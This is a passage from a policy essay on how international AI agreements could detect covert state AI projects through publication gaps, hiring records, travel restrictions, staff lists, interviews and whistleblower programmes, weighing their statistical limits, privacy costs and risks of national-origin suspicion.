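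The result for regular authors overstates how well detection would work in practice, because it assumes that people fall silent independently. An employer that tightens its publishing rules can silence all 100 at once. Analysts also have to wait a year, or longer if papers the ten had already submitted keep coming out. After six months, about 14 of the 100 would normally have published nothing, and the project would raise that to about 22. An ordinary group would reach 22 between 1 and 2 per cent of the time, so a monitor following several hundred such groups would get several false alarms every six months.

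The disappearance would also be easy to hide. If each of the ten published one paper during the year, perhaps from work finished earlier, the number of authors with no papers that year would fall back to about two. Analysts could count papers instead, and the group's total would drop from about 400 to 370. But the total normally varies by about 20 either way, so a drop of 30 or more would happen by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

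The Chinese government would not need a foreign study to think of this, because the state-run newspaper Global Times has published the story of Flyorov's discovery. Liu's *停更学术期刊,让美国原子弹计划露了馅* (the halt in academic papers gave away the American bomb project) tells the story there, and anyone planning a covert project in Beijing could be expected to know it.

### Silence at AI laboratories

Many of the people who matter to frontier AI publish only occasionally, because researchers who leave universities for industry publish much less. The figures from Akcigit and colleagues cover AI researchers in general and stop in 2021, so they don't give publication rates for the leading laboratories today. Safe Superintelligence has published no papers, so its publication record would look the same if ten of its staff were working for a government.

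Developers of the leading closed AI models have already stopped disclosing as much as OpenAI did about GPT-3, much as physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940, but for commercial reasons. An analyst who applied Flyorov's reasoning might have concluded that the US government had taken over the work, although competition was enough to explain the change.

University researchers are easier to track because they publish regularly. A state that recruited a covert team from its universities could therefore leave a visible gap in publications, particularly if it took most of one research group. It could recruit infrastructure engineers with less risk of detection, because they seldom publish wherever they work. LinkedIn profiles are not much help either, since many people neglect them for years, whether or not they are working in secret.

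The contributor lists of some Chinese laboratories are more useful, but ordinary turnover in them is high. Of the 63 people credited on Xiaomi's first MiMo paper, 34 are missing from the core team on the January 2026 paper. Some may appear further down the credits, and others may have moved to another product or left. DeepSeek's V4 report is clearer because it marks the contributors who have left. Any who never turned up at another employer would give an analyst a short list of people to ask about, though most would probably be between jobs or starting companies.

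### China's travel restrictions

Since 2025 China has made it harder for its leading AI researchers to travel. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* traces the policy to March 2025, when Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States. Informal controls on DeepSeek's staff followed in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said that by 26 May government agencies had begun requiring important AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba, to get approval before going abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies were asking top researchers to hand in their passports.

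China later adopted investment regulations, effective 1 July 2026, that restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. It had long placed similar limits on sensitive researchers and on executives of state-owned companies, so the main change was extending them to private firms.

A government running a secret project would want to keep its staff at home, but a government without one also has good reasons for the restrictions. The Decoder lists data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff among them. Suppose Beijing would impose such restrictions with 90 per cent probability if it had a covert project and 70 per cent if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, and an analyst who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a project should raise that to 12.5 per cent.

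An analyst could learn more from the details of the travel restrictions than from their existence. When the restrictions applied only to DeepSeek, they suggested which company officials valued most, but this became less clear once officials extended them to other firms. A stronger clue would be the authorities starting to refuse travel to one team while still allowing it for most of a company's researchers. Outsiders could perhaps learn of such refusals from conference organisers, who know which speakers have cancelled.

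The restrictions also make other absences harder to interpret. Before 2025, if several well-known Chinese researchers stopped attending foreign conferences, it would have been worth asking why. Now the restrictions are an obvious explanation for all of them, including any who have moved to secret work. Someone without a passport also can't easily go abroad to report a covert project, which weakens Scher's suggestion of offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

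Over several years, the restrictions could also make foreign AI researchers less likely to notice when a younger Chinese researcher stops publishing, or to know what she was capable of. They still know many of their Chinese colleagues personally, but they will meet fewer of the younger ones while the restrictions last. The scientists who judged Soviet physics correctly in 1945 relied on having met the people who did it, and had last met them about eight years earlier.

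## What an agreement could do with hiring signals

The parties to an AI agreement could deliberately gather the kind of personal knowledge that Western scientists happened to have of Soviet physicists. Most published proposals include some way to get information from the people who build AI, but very few include tracking where those people work, and those that do give it only a few lines.

### Personnel evidence in existing proposals

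Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which might detect violations without the others. Three depend on chips or on devices attached to them. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. These rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret among hundreds of people. They need no new technology, so states could start them at short notice, but a violator could limit the secret to a small team that it had vetted and monitored. Baker and colleagues therefore call their effectiveness unclear. They rank open-source information, such as news reports and social media posts, lower still, among 15 supplementary methods that are narrow or easy to evade. Hiring data from public profiles would fall into this last group.

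Scher and Thiergart come closer to a hiring measure. Their catalogue includes "Tracking of relevant personnel", which would involve confirming that experts in frontier AI, chip design and chip fabrication are not working on covert national projects. They say only that "various measures" could do this.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make such tracking part of a treaty. Article IX lists monitoring the employment status of researchers who used to work on restricted topics or who now work in neighbouring areas. It cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs and in touch with foreign colleagues. The centre gave people a reason not to sell their skills, so it is a better precedent for supporting researchers than for monitoring them.

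Scher's later catalogue has no separate entry for employment. It mentions hiring briefly under financial intelligence, and only for organisations and people already considered high-risk. Financial records are a sensible place to look, because a project can tell its staff not to update their LinkedIn profiles but still has to pay them.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification. Six include satellite surveillance, five protect whistleblowers, four use interviews or human intelligence, and two monitor researchers' employment. The last two, the draft agreement and the catalogue by Scher and Thiergart, share an author, so employment monitoring has little independent support so far.

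### Four ways to use the signal

The table lists four measures that an agreement could combine. The first and last draw on existing proposals, the staff list extends one, and the notice rule is our addition.

| Measure | Who collects the information | Who sees it | What happens after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching open and financial records | National intelligence agencies | Their own government, and others if it shares | Closer intelligence work, then a formal question |
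| Staff lists at declared laboratories | The laboratory, with resident auditors checking | The auditors, who report discrepancies | The laboratory explains where the missing people are |
| Notice of group moves | The new employer | The agreement's technical body | The employer explains why it gave no notice |
| Interviews and inspections | Inspectors | The agreement's governing council | The council closes the case or takes it further |

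Governments can watch open records without anyone's permission, and some presumably already do. Baker and colleagues give two reasons for leaving this to national agencies. States have spent decades building their intelligence services, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. An international body allowed to spy would also create new risks for every member. Countries with weak services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

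Intelligence agencies may be reluctant to share what they find. Under a common rule of intelligence-sharing, whoever receives a secret may not pass it on without the originator's consent, and the rule can apply even to oversight bodies. Hiring records are easier to share because a government can show others public profiles or author lists without exposing an informant or an intercepted message, even if a secret source told it where to look.

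A laboratory that stayed open under a ban could declare its technical staff every few months. These lists would help show when existing staff were reassigned, which a count of new hires misses. The draft agreement would place American and Chinese auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories. As a domestic precedent, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

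An auditor with a staff list could check that the people on it still come to work. Scher suggests borrowing the methods companies use to catch employees with a secret second job, such as checking badge logs and network activity. If forty engineers remained on the payroll but none had entered the building for two months, the auditor could ask where they had gone. A government that controlled the laboratory could forge the logs, so the auditor would also need to know the staff by sight. The lists would not cover universities or military institutes unless the agreement declared them high-risk too.

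Under the draft agreement, sales of AI chips between members would go ahead with a presumption of approval, but the technical body would track them. A notice rule could treat hiring similarly. An employer that took on five or more people from an agreed list within four months would have to report the hires and describe the work, but would not need permission. Microsoft would have had to file such a notice when it hired most of Inflection's staff, assuming enough of them were on the list.

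The notice rule would help even though a covert project would not file, because notices from lawful employers would explain many innocent surges before anyone investigated them. Scher similarly argues that if research plans must be registered in advance, a violator has to avoid the register, which is a flagrant violation.

The draft agreement also has a procedure for following up an alarm. A worried government would notify the other government, which would have to acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation were unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could collect documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve a challenge inspection. The inspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it.

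Challenge inspections go to a suspected site, so they suit evidence about buildings better than evidence about people. A hiring alarm produces names and perhaps an employer, so the next step would usually be interviews. Inspectors could speak separately to several new recruits and compare their accounts of the job. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow, agreed range to protect company secrets. Recruits can agree on a false story beforehand, though they may struggle to tell it convincingly.

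Inspections would also be scarce. The draft allows at most 20 a year in any one country, and the 35 false alarms a year in the earlier example of clumped hiring could exceed that limit if most of them arose in one country. Each inspection also needs the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and China. Unless the accused member has to abstain, either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no member has yet requested one. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches.

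### Choosing where to look

Writing about lie detectors, Scher observes that even weak or unreliable signals could be useful to prompt further investigation, and the same is true of hiring signals. When most alarms are false, an alarm can justify an email, a closer look at chip purchases or a few interviews, because little is lost if the suspicion is wrong.

The draft agreement would permit sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware, where there is "credible evidence" of a forbidden project. A count of job changes should not meet that standard on its own, so it cannot justify punishment. Punishment would require evidence about the work itself, such as testimony from someone on the project, code, or chips running an undeclared training job.

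Hiring signals would work best against a violator that has money and chips but few experienced people, and worst against the United States or China, which could reassign their own staff. The draft agreement depends most on those two countries complying, so detecting violations there would have to rely more on staff lists and whistleblowers.

Recruitment also creates witnesses, which may matter more than the count of hires. A project has to approach more people than it employs, and those who refuse know that somebody asked. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each person approached has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports is then

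1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of people approached. That is 63 per cent after 100 approaches and 95 per cent after 300. A careful recruiter would start with the people least likely to talk, so the true chance could be much lower. A government giving orders to its own employees would face fewer refusals.

An agreement could make people more likely to report by making it safe and worthwhile. The draft would make non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. Scher points to the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues warn that paying for reports about a state may look like paying citizens to betray their country.

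Scher also proposes sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project to find people willing to join. These would also affect real recruitment, because a researcher who received a mysterious offer could not tell whether it came from a covert laboratory or an inspector, and the safest response would be to report it. The tactic could also entrap people who would never have looked for such work.

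### Privacy and the freedom to change jobs

Employment monitoring would affect people who have done nothing wrong. The draft covers former researchers as well as current ones, has no expiry date, and anticipates a halt that might last decades. Someone who spent a year at OpenAI at 25 could still be reporting her employer at 50. The number of people affected depends on how widely officials define the neighbouring areas. Scher and colleagues put attendance at top AI conferences at about 70,000, many times the number of technical staff at the leading companies.

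Even a rule that requires only notice could limit people's choices. A bank hiring a data scientist might prefer one whom inspectors would not ask about. People who wanted to leave a laboratory together to start a company would have to explain their plans to an international body before telling their investors.

An agreement could reduce these drawbacks by recording only each person's employer and starting date, giving nobody the power to veto a move, and dropping people from the list after several years, once their knowledge was out of date. It could also copy the centre for Soviet scientists and pay for research posts in permitted fields. Researchers who lost their jobs to a ban would then have a reason to stay in contact, and officials would know where many of them worked without following them.

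Scher and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the present course is riskier because whoever built a controllable superintelligence could gain unrivalled power, with perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral controls and transparency as safeguards.

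That reply supports the agreement as a whole better than it supports employment monitoring, because a government could sign an agreement that tracked chips and protected whistleblowers but kept no list of researchers. Supporters of employment monitoring would need to show that it catches violations the other methods miss, and nobody has tested that. Scher himself considers whistleblower programmes minimally invasive and warns that some other mechanisms would need extreme care to prevent political repression and surveillance overreach.

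### Suspicion by national origin

The United States has recent experience of looking for foreign threats among scientists. In November 2018 the Department of Justice launched the China Initiative to combat economic espionage and trade-secret theft. It led to some serious convictions, including that of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aviation technology. But prosecutors also charged academics with concealing Chinese ties from universities and funding agencies, and several of those cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022.

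The department ended the programme the next month. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he had found no evidence that prosecutors acted out of prejudice. But he concluded that grouping the cases under one country's name had helped create a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

A hiring monitor could repeat this mistake even if no analyst were prejudiced. An American agency worried about a covert Chinese project would pay special attention to researchers who move to China, most of whom were probably born there. Sheehan and Zhuang counted ten returnees, all of whom had gone to known companies and universities, and an alarm for each return would have flagged every one of them.

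The best protection against unfair suspicion is to base the rules on experience and employer, apply the same rules in both countries, and publish how many alarms concern people of each nationality. Neutral rules can still flag some nationalities more often, because people are more likely to move to countries where they have family. Unfair suspicion would also damage the monitoring, which depends on researchers being willing to report a strange job offer. Researchers who think the authorities distrust them are less likely to report one, and some may leave the country.

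### Foreign recruitment and coercion

A reliable list of the people who can build frontier models would help anyone who wanted to hire, bribe or threaten them. The draft agreement protects poorly against this. Under Article IX, reports to the council should keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. But Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, including registers, to the American and Chinese verification efforts, which would build on those countries' intelligence services. If laboratories gave the technical body their staff lists, each country's intelligence services would receive the other country's lists.

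Some laboratories already publish contributor lists, so a foreign intelligence service would gain little from those names. It would gain more from the names of infrastructure engineers and of staff at companies that release no full list.

Laboratories could keep the lists on site, where auditors could read but not copy them, and the technical body would receive only totals and unexplained absences. As another compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. Both arrangements would make it harder for an outside government to connect small discrepancies at different laboratories.

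Interviews involve a similar trade-off. The draft would let a researcher's home country oversee the interview, to stop foreign officials from pressuring or recruiting her. But an observer from her own government could also stop her from admitting that she works on a secret project for it. Scher and Thiergart prefer neutral settings with guarantees of safety. Neutral settings are clearly better for finding covert state projects, so a government with something to hide would probably insist on sending an observer.

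### When people know they are being watched

A treaty would reveal the monitoring to everyone it covers, so people who disliked it could delete their profiles and a government planning to cheat could study the rules first. The draft agreement would forbid states from deliberately concealing activity from other members' intelligence-gathering. A government that ordered its researchers to remove their names from papers might be in breach, but a researcher who chose to close her LinkedIn account would not. The two would look alike from abroad, so the ban would be hard to enforce.

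Mandatory records would last better than voluntary ones, which is a reason to require staff lists and notices. For verification generally, Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details so that outsiders can test them and withholding others so that violators cannot be sure what will expose them. States could do this with a hiring monitor by publishing the criteria for listing people and keeping the thresholds secret.

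Evading a weak detection method can also expose a violator to a stronger one, as Baker and colleagues point out. A project that hired through front companies to stay below a threshold would need people to run them and banks to pay the salaries. Those people could become informants, and the payments would leave a financial trail.

Before relying on hiring signals, states could test how well they reveal a project that is trying to hide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which a team plays the adversary and looks for ways to evade verification. For hiring, one team could plan how to staff an imaginary project with fifty experienced people, using real labour markets and plausible cover stories, while a second team tried to find it among records from the same period. If the first team usually avoided detection by reassigning existing staff, that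 would be a reason to spend the money on auditors and whistleblowers instead. If the first team kept having to recruit from the same few laboratories, a short list of names would be worth maintaining.
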